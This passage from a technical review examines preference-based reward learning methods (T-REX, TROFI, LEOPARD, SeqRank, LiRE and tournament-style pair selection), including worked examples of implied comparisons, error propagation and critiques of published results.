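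The paper also estimates how fast the ambiguity shrinks. If each random preference removes half of the wrong rewards that remain, removing $x$% of them takes

$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

preferences, or seven for 99%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample preferences from the true reward in this way, and they present the added noise as a practical substitute.

The comparisons within a ranking are also far from random. In a ranking of twelve demonstrations, the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55, so all 66 together rule out no more reward functions than the 11 do. The argument is a good reason to prefer ranked demonstrations to unranked ones, but not to prefer a ranking to an equal number of separate comparisons.

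A second result gives a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible expected return and the average return of the demonstrations. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature total between the learned policy and the optimal one, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the reward at any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step adds 2 to the required gap. Worse demonstrators make the condition easier to meet, which fits the T-REX results. But the condition still requires an accurate reward, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases where ranking-based estimators of this type never learn an accurate reward.

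### TROFI: ranked trajectories offline

T-REX learns its reward from fixed recordings but trains the policy by letting it act in the environment. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy offline too. It is aimed at video game studios, which own large collections of player recordings but have no reward function for them. TROFI ranks a subset of the trajectories, trains a T-REX reward model on it and uses the model to assign a reward to every step in the full data set. An offline algorithm then trains the policy on this data, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions.

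On twelve data sets of simulated walking and running, TROFI averaged a normalised score of 84.8, against 82.7 for the same algorithm with the true reward. The rankings came from true returns, and Sestini and colleagues chose the share of trajectories to rank (100%, 50%, 10% or 5%) separately for each data set, based on the results. If the same share is used for every data set, the average falls to between 80.0 and 82.3, and TROFI no longer outperforms the true reward.

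It is still impressive that ranking 5% of the trajectories, only ten of them for one Hopper data set, worked about as well as ranking them all. The reward model clearly contributed, since a constant reward averaged 36 and random rewards 25. The results from the 3D game are less informative because TROFI's score of 34.5 was close to the 33.1 from a constant reward and the 33.8 from copying the recorded actions.

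On some data sets, policies trained with TROFI scored much higher than those trained on the true reward, for instance 55.1 to 48.2 on one HalfCheetah data set. Sestini and colleagues attribute this to the learned reward making future returns easier for the offline algorithm to predict. When they rescaled the true reward to resemble the learned one, its results also improved. A policy can therefore score well partly because the scale of the learned reward suits the algorithm.

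### Preferences and demonstrations as partial orders

T-REX compares demonstrations only with each other, so its reward model never learns that a demonstration is better than what the agent is currently doing. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025), by a different team, adds that information with a method called LEOPARD, which represents all feedback as partial orders. LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent has done and deliberately bad ones below it. Any available rankings within either group are added to the same order.

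For each trajectory $i$ in an order, the model gives the probability of choosing it from a set that contains $i$ and everything ranked below it:

$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(\beta \hat R(i))}{\exp(\beta \hat R(i))+\sum_{k\ \text{below}\ i}\exp(\beta \hat R(k))}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable that kind of feedback is. With two trajectories and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model, and with a complete ranking it is the Plackett-Luce model. If the order doesn't rank two trajectories relative to each other, neither appears in the other's sum.

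LEOPARD treats each pairwise preference as a separate order of two segments, and only the demonstrations form larger orders. Brown and colleagues keep the preferences separate so that contradictory ones can stay in the data. As a result, the method adds no implied comparisons between preferences.

The LEOPARD experiments used four simulated tasks, with scripted feedback and 16 runs per setting. The baselines were two other methods that combine preferences with demonstrations. Given both preferences and good demonstrations, LEOPARD beat them on all four tasks. On HalfCheetah it reached a return of 5,650, against 1,540 for the better baseline. But LEOPARD also received the ranking of the demonstrations, which the baselines could not use, and its loss includes a term that smooths the reward over time. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the ranking and the smoothing from the benefit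 of partial orders, and T-REX was not among the baselines.

Combining feedback types had mixed results when the total amount of feedback stayed roughly constant. Preferences plus good demonstrations worked best on HalfCheetah, while good plus bad demonstrations worked best on a grid-navigation task. Good demonstrations alone beat every mixture on Lunar Lander and Ant.

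## SeqRank: adding comparisons by transitivity

T-REX needs a ranking before training starts, which works for a dozen recordings but not for an agent whose behaviour keeps changing. SeqRank (Hwang et al., 2023) builds small pieces of a ranking during the usual online loop. The person still answers ordinary pairwise questions, but the program chooses the pairs so that they share segments and adds the comparisons that follow by transitivity to the training set.

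### Defenders and challengers

Labelling happens in rounds. In each round the program collects N labels and then refits the reward model. A round of SeqRank works as follows:

1. Draw a segment at random from the replay buffer, the store of the agent's past experience. This is the first defender.
2. Draw a segment that has not yet appeared. This is the challenger.
3. Ask the person which of the two is better.
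4. Pick the next defender. In the sequential version it is the challenger, whether it won or lost. In the root version it is the winner, so the defender is always the best segment so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N labels. Add every comparison that follows by transitivity, and train on the asked and implied comparisons together with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The root version is named after the tree that its labels form, whose root is the best segment so far. A new segment that loses to the root goes below it, and one that wins becomes the new root, with the whole old tree below it.

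N labels now involve N+1 segments instead of the 2N that independent pairs would use, so sample diversity falls from 2 to about 1.

Hwang and colleagues assume uniformness, completeness and transitivity. Uniformness means that every segment in the buffer is equally likely to come up, and completeness means that the person always prefers one of the two segments, which excludes ties. The implied comparisons depend on completeness and transitivity, while uniformness matters only for working out averages. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, in practice, the program also has to control which questions people get. SeqRank therefore can't do much with a data set of independent pairs that are already labelled.

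### Fifteen comparisons or twenty-six

The ten segments in the earlier example have returns of 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10, in that order, and the person comparing them always prefers the one with the higher return.

The sequential version compares each segment with the next. The returns go up, down, up, then down three times and up three times. Transitivity adds comparisons only within a stretch where returns keep rising or keep falling. The falling stretch 8, 6, 4, 3 gives six comparisons, three labeled and three implied, and so does the rising stretch 3, 7, 9, 10. The other three labels imply nothing further, so the nine labels give 15 comparisons in total. The segments with returns of 8 and 10 remain uncompared because the returns fall to 3 between them.

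In the root version, 5 beats 2 and then 1. Next, 8 replaces 5 as defender and beats 6, 4, 3 and 7 before losing to 9, which loses to 10. In the finished tree, 10 is above nine segments, 9 is above eight, 8 is above seven and 5 is above two. This gives 26 comparisons, 17 of them implied. All 19 missing comparisons are among the seven segments worth 1 to 7, so the root version finds the top of the ranking but leaves most of the rest unsorted.

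Other orders give other totals, so Hwang and colleagues work out the expected feedback efficiency over all of them. The smallest interesting case has three segments and two labels. The segments can arrive in six equally likely orders. In the sequential version, a third comparison follows if the returns rise twice or fall twice, which happens in two of the six orders. The average is therefore

$$\frac{2\times 3+4\times 2}{6}=2\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

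The root version also averages 2⅓, though the lucky orders are different. It gains the third comparison when the last segment is the best.

For longer rounds of the sequential version, consider any L consecutive segments. They rise all the way or fall all the way with probability 2/L!, and in that case their two ends form a comparison. A round of N labels has N+2−L such stretches, so the expected number of comparisons S is

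$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\sum_{L=2}^{N+1}(N+2-L)\,\frac{2}{L!}.$$

The number of comparisons per label approaches 2(e−2), or about 1.44. Hwang and colleagues give 1/(e−2), or about 1.39, from which they get their headline figure of 39.2% more comparisons. Their recurrence slightly undercounts the comparisons, so it understates the benefit of their method. For four segments, it gives 3.72 comparisons, while the average over the 24 possible orders is 3.75.

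The root version is easier to analyse. When the nth segment arrives, it is the best so far with probability 1/n, and then it ranks above all n−1 earlier segments. Otherwise it loses to the root and adds a single comparison. The expected addition is

$$\frac{1}{n}(n-1)+\frac{n-1}{n}\times 1=2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

which approaches 2 as the round gets longer. Efficiency is 1.57 for nine labels, 1.86 for 50 and 1.92 for 100. Nine labels yield 14.1 comparisons on average, so the example with 26 is a very favourable one. It has four changes of root, against an expected 1.9, and two of them come at the very end, where a new root ranks above the most segments. At the other extreme, if the first segment is the best of all, the root version adds no implied comparisons.

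### What feedback efficiency doesn't measure

Feedback efficiency counts comparisons but doesn't measure how much information each label provides. The root version has the highest feedback efficiency, but its labels provide the least information about the order of the segments. The tenth segment has only a 10% chance of beating the best of the first nine, and the fiftieth has a 2% chance, so the answers are usually predictable. If the person labelling is perfectly consistent, nine labels carry nine bits of information about the order when the comparisons are independent, about eight bits in the sequential version, and 6.2 in the root version. The root version's labels may still provide the most useful information, since training a policy depends more on identifying good behaviour than on determining which of two failures is worse.

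A mistake can even raise the efficiency. Suppose the person in the example once wrongly prefers 3 to 8. The segment worth 3 becomes the root and, by transitivity, ranks wrongly above 5, 8, 6 and 4 and correctly above 2 and 1. When 7 then beats 3, 7 also ranks wrongly above 8. The round now yields 37 comparisons instead of 26, and five of them are wrong. With independent pairs, one mistake would make one of the nine comparisons wrong.

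SeqRank also cannot detect such a mistake within a round. Every question introduces a new segment, so the labels form a tree. Because a tree has no loops, the person's answers cannot contradict each other, and a contradiction would be the only sign of a mistake.

### The price of dependence

Standard learning guarantees assume that training examples are independent, but implied comparisons aren't, since one segment can appear in many of them. Hwang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most $C\sqrt{(\Delta+1)/S}$. As before, $\Delta$ measures the dependence between comparisons. The factor $C$ depends on δ and on M, the number of segments in a round.

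The sequential version creates little dependence because its stretches are short. On average a stretch covers only one and a half labels before the direction changes. With high probability, $\Delta$ is at most

$$2+\ln\!\left(1+\frac{M}{\ln(1/(1-\delta))}\right),$$

so it grows with the logarithm of M. In the root version a late winner takes part in comparisons with everything that came before it, and the limit is M(2−δ)−3, which is nearly twice the number of segments.

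The paper uses these limits to derive how fast the gap between training loss and true loss closes as the number of rounds T grows. The rate is $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ for independent pairs and for the root version, and the slightly slower $\sqrt{(\ln T)^2/T}$ for the sequential version. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the root version generalises no worse than independent pairs.

That conclusion is too generous because the rates hold M fixed, which hides the root version's dependence on M in a constant. For one round of 50 labels with δ = 0.01, the square root in the bound is 0.14 for independent pairs, 0.41 for the sequential version and 1.03 for the root version, about seven times the value for independent pairs. $C$ has the opposite effect, because it grows with the square of M and independent pairs use about twice as many segments. The bound doesn't settle which version should generalise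 better, and Hwang and colleagues say they hope to find a tighter one.

They also prove that the training loss falls faster with SeqRank. The proof is based on the number of gradient steps. Training passes over the comparisons in batches, so having more comparisons adds steps, which lowers the loss. This is true, but a second pass over the original labels would add steps too.

### Results with a scripted teacher

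The experiments add SeqRank to Meta-Reward-Net, a 2022 method that adjusts the reward model partly based on how well the policy performs. An oracle teacher answered every question, so the preferences were always transitive. The table below shows averages over ten random seeds, with returns for the DeepMind Control tasks in the upper part and success rates in percent for the Meta-World tasks in the lower part. The last column gives the results for an agent trained on the true reward.

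| Task | Labels | Independent | Sequential | Root | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 400 | 862.5 | 883.7 | 907.5 | 957.3 |
| Cheetah Run | 200 | 690.2 | 715.8 | 739.4 | 886.9 |
| Quadruped Walk | 1,000 | 353.5 | 479.5 | 728.8 | 843.3 |
| Humanoid Walk | 40,000 | 114.3 | 141.3 | 163.8 | 272.5 |
| Hopper Hop | 4,000 | 26.2 | 37.3 | 100.1 | 273.5 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
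| Door Open | 10,000 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Drawer Open | 20,000 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 89.9 | 99.9 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 68.4 | 55.7 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| Window Open | 1,000 | 55.9 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 99.9 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 48.8 | 91.5 |

The root version did best on all eleven tasks. Its average score was 29.0% higher than that of independent pairs on the DeepMind Control tasks and 25.0% higher on Meta-World. These percentages are ratios of average scores, so tasks with large differences in return affect them most. Quadruped Walk alone accounts for 63% of the gain on DeepMind Control, and without it the improvement is 12.9%.

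Results varied a lot between seeds. On Drawer Open, for example, the standard deviation with independent pairs was 41.6 percentage points, which suggests that some runs mastered the task while others hardly ever opened the drawer. The root version's lead is more than twice its standard error only on Quadruped Walk and Hopper Hop. But eleven wins out of eleven would be very unlikely if the method made no difference, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

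The sequential version is less convincing. It improved the DeepMind Control average by 10.3% but the Meta-World average by only 1.2%. On Door Open and Hammer it made no real difference, and on Sweep Into it scored 12.7 percentage points lower than independent pairs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the dependence between its comparisons may have hurt generalisation. But the root version creates far more dependence and did very well on the same tasks, which is odd if dependence was the cause.

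They also varied the number of labels on Quadruped Walk from 100 to 4,000. With enough labels, the root version outperformed the agent trained on the true reward. Hwang and colleagues say this is because the learned reward is dense, giving useful feedback at every step. As with TROFI, a high score can come partly from a reward that is easier to optimise.

### People and a real robot

Thirty-five people also trained a simulated cheetah to run. Five of them started from scratch and gave 200 labels, while the other 30 gave 20 labels each to fine-tune models that had already learned from a scripted teacher. Satisfaction followed the same order as performance, and the root version scored highest, at 3.93 out of five. The participants mostly judged clips by how far the cheetah moved.

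Among the five people who started from scratch, the sequential version produced an average reward 38.6% higher than independent pairs, and the root version 47.7% higher. With the oracle, on the same task and with the same number of labels, the gains were 3.7% and 7.1%. Five people are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, but the larger gains are consistent with the idea that a clip carried over from the last question helps people in a way that simulations don't capture. On a harder task, people's mistakes might cancel this benefit.

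In the last experiment, a UR-5 robot arm had to place a block at a target position. The policy chose among eight directions of movement. It trained for 20,000 steps in simulation and then for 3,000 on the real arm, with a new reward model and 800 labels.

| Method | Success rate | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 34.4% | 75.8% |
| Sequential | 41.0% | 80.9% |
| Root | 50.5% | 84.9% |

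The success rates are a fair comparison. The accuracies are harder to interpret, because pairs that include the best segment usually have a large gap in return and are easy to predict. Higher accuracy indicates a better reward model only if all three models were tested on the same pairs.

### Implied comparisons or better opponents?

The root version differs from independent pairs mainly in adding implied comparisons and in repeatedly asking people about the best segment so far. Hwang and colleagues attribute the gains to the larger number of comparisons. If they are right, the gains should roughly follow the extra comparisons, which equal about 40% of the number of labels in the sequential version and up to 100% in the root version. They do on DeepMind Control, where the sequential version achieves 36% of the root version's improvement. On Meta-World it achieves 5%, which looks more like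 an effect of repeatedly using the best segment. A success on Meta-World is also the kind of event that would keep one segment the best for a long time.

The ten-segment example suggests that the two features depend on each other. For SeqRank, the table repeats the earlier calculation of each segment's total push at the start of training.

| True return | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
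| Root, nine labels only | +0.5 | 0 | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Root, all 26 comparisons | +4.5 | +3.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Sequential, all 15 comparisons | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | −3 | −0.5 | −1 |

With the labels alone, the segment worth 8 gets four times the push of the segment worth 10 because it held the top place for longer. The implied comparisons correct this by giving the three best segments exactly the push that a complete ranking would. The sequential version pushes the segment worth 3 down hardest, although two segments are worse, because it was at the bottom of two long stretches. The distortion from asking about the best segment arises at the start of training, and further training on the nine labels would eventually correct it even without the implied comparisons.

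The published comparison of the three methods can't separate these effects, because none of the three trains on the root version's answers alone. A fair test of a variant that does would also give each method the same number of gradient steps. Choi and colleagues later compared SeqRank directly with a full sort, which addresses a different question.

### Joining the rounds together

SeqRank builds a new tree in each round, so ten rounds of nine labels produce ten separate trees, and we cannot use transitivity to compare segments in different trees. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FLIP*, see this as a cause of fragmented training signals and slow learning. Their Global Tree (GTree) extends SeqRank by combining the preferences from all rounds into one structure.

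Linking rounds is attractive because one extra label can add many comparisons. If two rounds of the root version have ten segments each, a label comparing the two winners puts the better winner above all ten segments of the other round. But feedback efficiency overstates the benefit most in this case. Later rounds usually come from a better policy, so many of the ten comparisons would rank recent behaviour above clumsy early behaviour, as the reward model probably does already. And if the person gets that one label wrong, all ten comparisons are based on the mistake.

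*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) reports a related effect for IMPEC, a method that derives preferences from a ranked chain. With the same 600 questions as its baseline, IMPEC produced a more tightly clustered preference graph with shorter average paths between segments. The graph is therefore better connected, but connectivity alone doesn't guarantee an accurate reward, as Pukdee and colleagues showed with text preferences.

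Liu and colleagues also propose FLIP, which switches between GTree and ordinary independent pairs according to how well each has performed so far. They report that GTree makes the reward model converge faster and that FLIP improves learning further. Switching makes sense if early training needs variety and later training needs finer distinctions, or if another task needs the reverse. How useful switching is outside a simulator depends on how performance is measured, because someone who needs preference learning has no true reward for scoring GTree against independent pairs.

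### Which pair should come next?

SeqRank uses a fixed rule to decide which segments to compare. Tournament organisers also have to decide whom to pair, and one method they use is the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar running scores. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested this system on simulated preferences in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*.

Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, works out the current Bradley-Terry probability p that one item beats another and favours the pairs for which

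$$p\,(1-p)$$

is largest. The product peaks at p = 0.5, so the method asks about close contests. In the root version of SeqRank, by contrast, most challengers have little chance of winning. The rule has a weakness of its own, because it ignores how well the program already knows the two scores. Two items that are certainly equal look just as informative as two items about which nothing is known. Christiano and colleagues' use of disagreement between reward models addresses that uncertainty more directly, although it sometimes did worse than random pairs.

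The simulation used 100 items whose true values came from a normal distribution. The answers were noisy and could be ties. Each method's score was the correlation between its estimates and the true values. Comparing all 4,950 pairs gave a correlation of about 0.96. Among the methods that used around 550 comparisons, only the full Swiss tournaments consistently beat random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit, and Swiss InfoGain even beat comparing every pair.

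Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos give inconsistent figures for how many comparisons Swiss InfoGain uses, about 550 in one experiment and just under 2,500 on average in another. Random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake it, which they call an 86% saving, consistent with the larger figure. At 2,500 comparisons the method is still impressive, but it uses about half as many as a full round-robin, rather than the ninth that 550 would imply. The baseline may also be weaker than it should be, because its fit stops after 20 gradient steps with a step size of 0.01. This leaves the scores close to their starting point when each item has only about 11 comparisons.

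A more basic limitation for trajectory preferences is that the study gives every item its own free score, whereas a reward model generalises between similar segments. Random pairs should therefore work better for trajectories than this simulation suggests. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos say that they address the choice of pairs, while a reward model still has to spread the signal across every state in a trajectory. They trained no policy. They also note that a program can prepare random pairs in advance, but a tournament needs the answers from one round before it can choose pairs for the next.

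*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) does, however, use a Swiss tournament in reinforcement learning, to choose between reward functions that a vision-language model has written as code. It trains an agent on each candidate reward function, and a model compares recordings of two agents at a time and picks the better agent. With ten candidates and five rounds, a tournament takes at most 25 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 45. Ties in the standings go to the candidate that faced stronger opponents, so a win over a good agent can count for more than a win over a poor one. The tournament does this without adding implied comparisons to a training set.

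## LiRE: sorting trajectories into one list

SeqRank leaves many pairs undecided because each new segment is compared with only one earlier segment. In LiRE (Listwise Reward Estimation), which Choi and colleagues developed for the offline setting, a person compares each new segment with segments in a ranked list until its position is determined. The person still compares two segments at a time and can call them tied. The reward model then trains on every pair in the list.

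### Finding a place by binary search

The list consists of groups, ordered from worst to best, and all the segments in a group count as equally good. The program places a new segment as follows:

1. Ask the person to compare the new segment with one from the middle group.
2. If they call a tie, add the new segment to that group and stop.
3. If the new segment wins, repeat the search among the groups above. If it loses, repeat it among the groups below.
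4. When no groups are left to check, insert the segment as a new group at that point.

Each answer roughly halves the number of possible places, so placing a segment in a list of seven groups takes at most three questions, and in a list of fifteen at most four. Inserting the ten segments from the earlier example in the same order takes 24 labels. No order takes more than 25, which is close to the theoretical minimum of 22. The finished list contains all 45 pairwise comparisons, 21 of which are implied by the others and need no label.

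The implied comparisons again correct the first training step. With only the 24 labels, that step would raise the score of the segment worth 3 and lower the score of the segment worth 7, because the latter happened to be compared with better segments.

Ties can put wrong comparisons in the list even when the teacher makes no mistakes. Choi and colleagues use segments of 25 steps with a true reward of up to 10 per step, and their scripted teacher calls a tie if the returns differ by less than 12.5. Suppose segments with returns of 90 and 110 both tie with one that has a return of 100. All three end up in one group, although the teacher would prefer 110 to 90. If the program then compares a new segment with a return of 104 to the one with 90, the new segment wins and ranks above the whole group, including the segment with 110.

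### Fewer segments, more comparisons

LiRE uses several labels on each segment, so it covers fewer segments. The table shows what 100 labels yield. The first four rows assume no ties, and the SeqRank rows are averages over random orders.

| Method | Distinct segments | Training comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 200 | 100 |
| SeqRank, sequential | 101 | 143 |
| SeqRank, root | 101 | 192 |
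| LiRE without ties | at least 26 | at least 325 |
| LiRE on Meta-World, with ties | about 47 | about 1,130 |

For a list of M segments, feedback efficiency grows in proportion to M/log M, while sample diversity falls in proportion to 1/log M. LiRE therefore needs long lists to gain a clear advantage in feedback efficiency. With 25 labels, it yields 45 comparisons, about the same as the root version of SeqRank, which averages 44.

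Ties account for much of LiRE's efficiency in practice. A tie ends the search early and keeps the number of groups small, at about nine per list in the Meta-World experiments. Placing a new segment takes about two comparisons, which gives a sample diversity of 0.47 and a feedback efficiency of 11.3.

Choi and colleagues start a new list after every 100 labels because a longer list takes more questions per segment. 500 labels therefore produce five lists. Without ties, 500 labels would rank at least 89 segments in a single list, or at least 130 in five lists. The single list would still contain more comparisons (3,916 versus 1,625) because segments in different lists are not compared with each other.

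### The linear score function

LiRE also changes the formula that turns returns into probabilities. The general form uses a score function $\phi$:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\phi(\hat R(A))}{\phi(\hat R(A))+\phi(\hat R(B))}.$$

The standard model uses $\phi(x)=\exp(x)$. Choi and colleagues use $\phi(x)=x$, so the odds that A beats B depend on the ratio of the returns, $\hat R(A)/\hat R(B)$, instead of their difference. This requires positive returns, so their reward model gives each step a reward of $1+\tanh(f)$, where $f$ is the network's raw output. Each step's reward therefore lies between 0 and 2.

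Suppose each of four segments beats the next worst with probability 2/3, or odds of 2. Their returns could be 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 with the exponential score, or 1, 2, 4 and 8 with the linear score. The gap between the best two is a third of the range with the exponential score and 57% with the linear one. The linear score therefore produces larger differences among high rewards from the same evidence, and Choi and colleagues suggest that this helps the policy distinguish the best behaviour from good behaviour.

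The LiRE paper describes the linear score as equivalent to taking the exponential of the ordinary reward. That is true of a segment's return, but not of the rewards at each step. For example, a segment with step rewards of 1 and 1 has the same return as one with 2 and 0, but if we take the exponential of each step reward, the totals become 5.4 and 8.4. Changing the score function can therefore change which trajectory the reward model favours, as well as how strongly.

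The linear score also makes the model spread its rewards further to fit consistent answers. With the exponential score, the model predicts a win with 95% probability when one return exceeds the other by 2.9, or 0.12 per step over 25 steps. With the linear score, one return must be 19 times the other, for example 38 and 2.

### Results on Meta-World

Choi and colleagues collected new data by recording partly trained agents on eight Meta-World tasks, because a policy can do well on older offline data sets even with a wrong reward. Their scripted teacher made no labeling errors. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over six random seeds, for 500 and 1,000 labels. The results for independent pairs use the exponential score, and those for LiRE use the linear score.

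| Task | True reward | Independent, 500 | LiRE, 500 | Independent, 1,000 | LiRE, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 88.3 | 9.6 | 67.2 | 9.3 | 83.1 |
| Box Close | 93.4 | 10.3 | 51.5 | 17.1 | 89.1 |
| Dial Turn | 75.4 | 50.2 | 79.1 | 59.1 | 76.9 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 79.8 | 77.5 | 90.8 | 75.9 |
| Button Press Topdown Wall | 56.3 | 0.1 | 79.1 | 0.6 | 81.5 |
| Sweep Into | 78.8 | 24.8 | 49.1 | 26.1 | 57.7 |
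| Drawer Open | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 99.7 |
| Lever Pull | 98.5 | 50.5 | 95.7 | 50.9 | 99.5 |

LiRE beat independent pairs on every task except Sweep, often by a wide margin. With 200 labels, it did better than independent pairs with 1,000 labels on seven of the eight tasks.

On Sweep, doubling the labels did not help LiRE. OPRL, which collects labels for pairs on which several reward models disagree, reached 94.1% there with 500 labels. Choi and colleagues note that LiRE's best policy during training was competitive on Sweep, but a user without the true reward couldn't identify that policy.

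LiRE had more mixed results on a second data set, which combined expert, noisy and random behaviour on three tasks. With 500 labels, it reached 50.2% on Hammer, where no other method exceeded 8%. On Sweep, it was only two points ahead of Preference Transformer. On Box Close, it reached 25.3%, compared with 41.0% for DPPO, which trains a policy on preferences without a reward model.

### The list or the score function?

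The main experiments introduce the list and the linear score together, so Choi and colleagues also tested each separately. On Box Close with 500 labels, the success rate was 10.3% with neither, 22.7% with only the list, 11.3% with only the linear score and 51.5% with both. Combining them therefore raised the success rate by more than the sum of their separate gains. On Sweep Into, however, the linear score alone reached 49.7%, and adding the list did not improve on that.

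Averages over all eight tasks show a more complicated pattern. They are calculated from the published results for each task with 500 labels. The main experiments used 300 epochs, where an epoch is normally one pass through the training comparisons.

| Score function and training | Independent pairs | SeqRank | LiRE's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 300 epochs | 40.4 | 50.3 | 45.9 |
| Linear, 300 epochs | 53.7 | 61.8 | 74.8 |
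| Exponential, 5,000 epochs | 56.7 | not reported | 74.6 |
| Linear, 5,000 epochs | not reported | not reported | 81.0 |

At 300 epochs, the list alone adds 5 points and the linear score alone adds 13. But LiRE's list yields about eleven times as many comparisons as independent pairs do, so each epoch should contain about eleven times as many gradient steps. Those extra steps could account for all 5 of the list's points. Training on independent pairs for 5,000 epochs, which takes roughly one and a half times as many steps as 300 epochs on LiRE's list, adds 16 points without any new comparisons.

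The stronger evidence for the list comes from long training, where it beats independent pairs by 18 points when both use the exponential score. The list still gets more gradient steps, but those should matter less after 5,000 epochs.

Long training also reduces the benefit of the linear score. Using it with the list adds 29 points at 300 epochs but only 6 at 5,000. Most of those 6 come from Button Press Topdown Wall, where the result may be a mistake because its mean and standard deviation are identical to those for Button Press Topdown. The linear score may mainly help the model spread out its rewards sooner, and the exponential score also spreads them out if training lasts long enough.

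None of these experiments trains on the binary-search labels without the implied comparisons, so part of the list's advantage could come from better-chosen questions or repeated segments.

### How long should a list be?

Choi and colleagues varied the number of labels per list while keeping the total at 500 and using the linear score throughout. With one label per list, the pairs are independent.

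| Labels per list | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 36.9 | 59.5 | 53.6 | 65.1 | 71.3 | 67.2 | 77.7 |
| Lever Pull | 70.2 | 69.8 | 70.5 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |

A single list did best on both tasks. The difference between 100 and 500 labels per list is small compared with the variation between seeds, but it does not support the idea that shorter lists help by adding variety. Ties may explain why, since the length of a search depends on the number of groups, and with a fixed threshold for ties, the number of groups stops growing long before the number of segments does.

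Shorter lists have practical advantages, though. Each question depends on the previous answer, so several people cannot easily build one list together, but they could build five lists in parallel. The program can also use finished lists to choose segments for the next one. Choi and colleagues tried this with OPRL's disagreement rule, which improved results on Sweep Into and Lever Pull but worsened them on Button Press Topdown.

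### A full list or SeqRank's partial ones

With the linear score and 500 labels, LiRE averaged 74.8% and SeqRank 61.8%. With 1,000 labels, the averages were 82.9% and 67.5%. About half of the difference at 500 labels comes from the Button Press Topdown Wall task. LiRE also beat SeqRank on three DeepMind Control tasks. On Walker Walk, for example, LiRE's return was 822 and SeqRank's was 699.

But SeqRank did better than LiRE's list when both used the exponential score, at 50.3% against 45.9%. This was mostly because of Lever Pull, where SeqRank reached 95.7% with the exponential score and only 74.3% with the linear one. Choi and colleagues used the linear score for their direct comparison because SeqRank did better with it overall. At 300 epochs, whether a full list does better than partial ones depends on the score function.

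The LiRE experiments also seem to have used SeqRank's sequential version. SeqRank's lists had 2.3 groups on average, which fits that version's short rising and falling stretches, and the feedback efficiency quoted for SeqRank is the one Hwang and colleagues give for the sequential version. The root version performed much better in Hwang and colleagues' Meta-World experiments, so the LiRE results don't show that a full list is better than SeqRank's root version.

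In a small human test, one of LiRE's authors gave 200 labels for each method on new recordings of Button Press Topdown. The success rates were as follows.

| Score function | Independent pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 38.0% | 40.9% | 78.3% |
| Linear | 43.3% | 74.1% | 90.7% |

The list helped a great deal here, even with the exponential score. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one person, who knew what the experiment was testing.

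Choi and colleagues also tried a listwise loss based on the Plackett-Luce model, which compares ten segments at a time. It treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart, although the answers contain no information about those distances. The ordinary pairwise loss did better on five of the eight tasks with 500 labels and on six with 1,000. With 500 labels, the pairwise loss averaged 74.8% and the listwise loss 67.0%, but the averages were almost the same without Button Press Topdown Wall. On Sweep, the listwise loss reached 99.5%, 22 points more than the pairwise loss, so the ranked list did not limit LiRE's performance on that task.

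### How one wrong answer spreads

Suppose a list has seven segments, ordered from worst to best and each in its own group, and a new segment is better than all of them. The program first asks the person to compare it with the fourth. If the person wrongly prefers the fourth, the program searches only the bottom three. The new segment then beats the second and third and lands just below the fourth. This one error places it below four segments, although the person compared it with only one of them.

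A mistake on the second question would put the segment wrongly below two others, and a mistake on the third below one. If each answer is wrong with probability $p$, the expected number of wrong comparisons is

$$4p+2p+p=7p.$$

The average number of errors here is the same as if the person had compared the new segment with all seven, but binary search groups the errors together. With $p=0.1$, the new segment lands in the right place 73% of the time, while seven separate answers would all be right only 48% of the time.

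The mistake can also cause later segments to be misplaced. The misplaced segment is now fourth in a list of eight, which is where the program starts its next search. Suppose the next segment is the second best so far. It correctly loses to the misplaced segment, beats the segments at positions two and three, and ends up below the same four segments that it should beat. One wrong answer has now put eight pairs in the wrong order. The program can't detect the mistake, because every answer the person gave agrees with the finished list.

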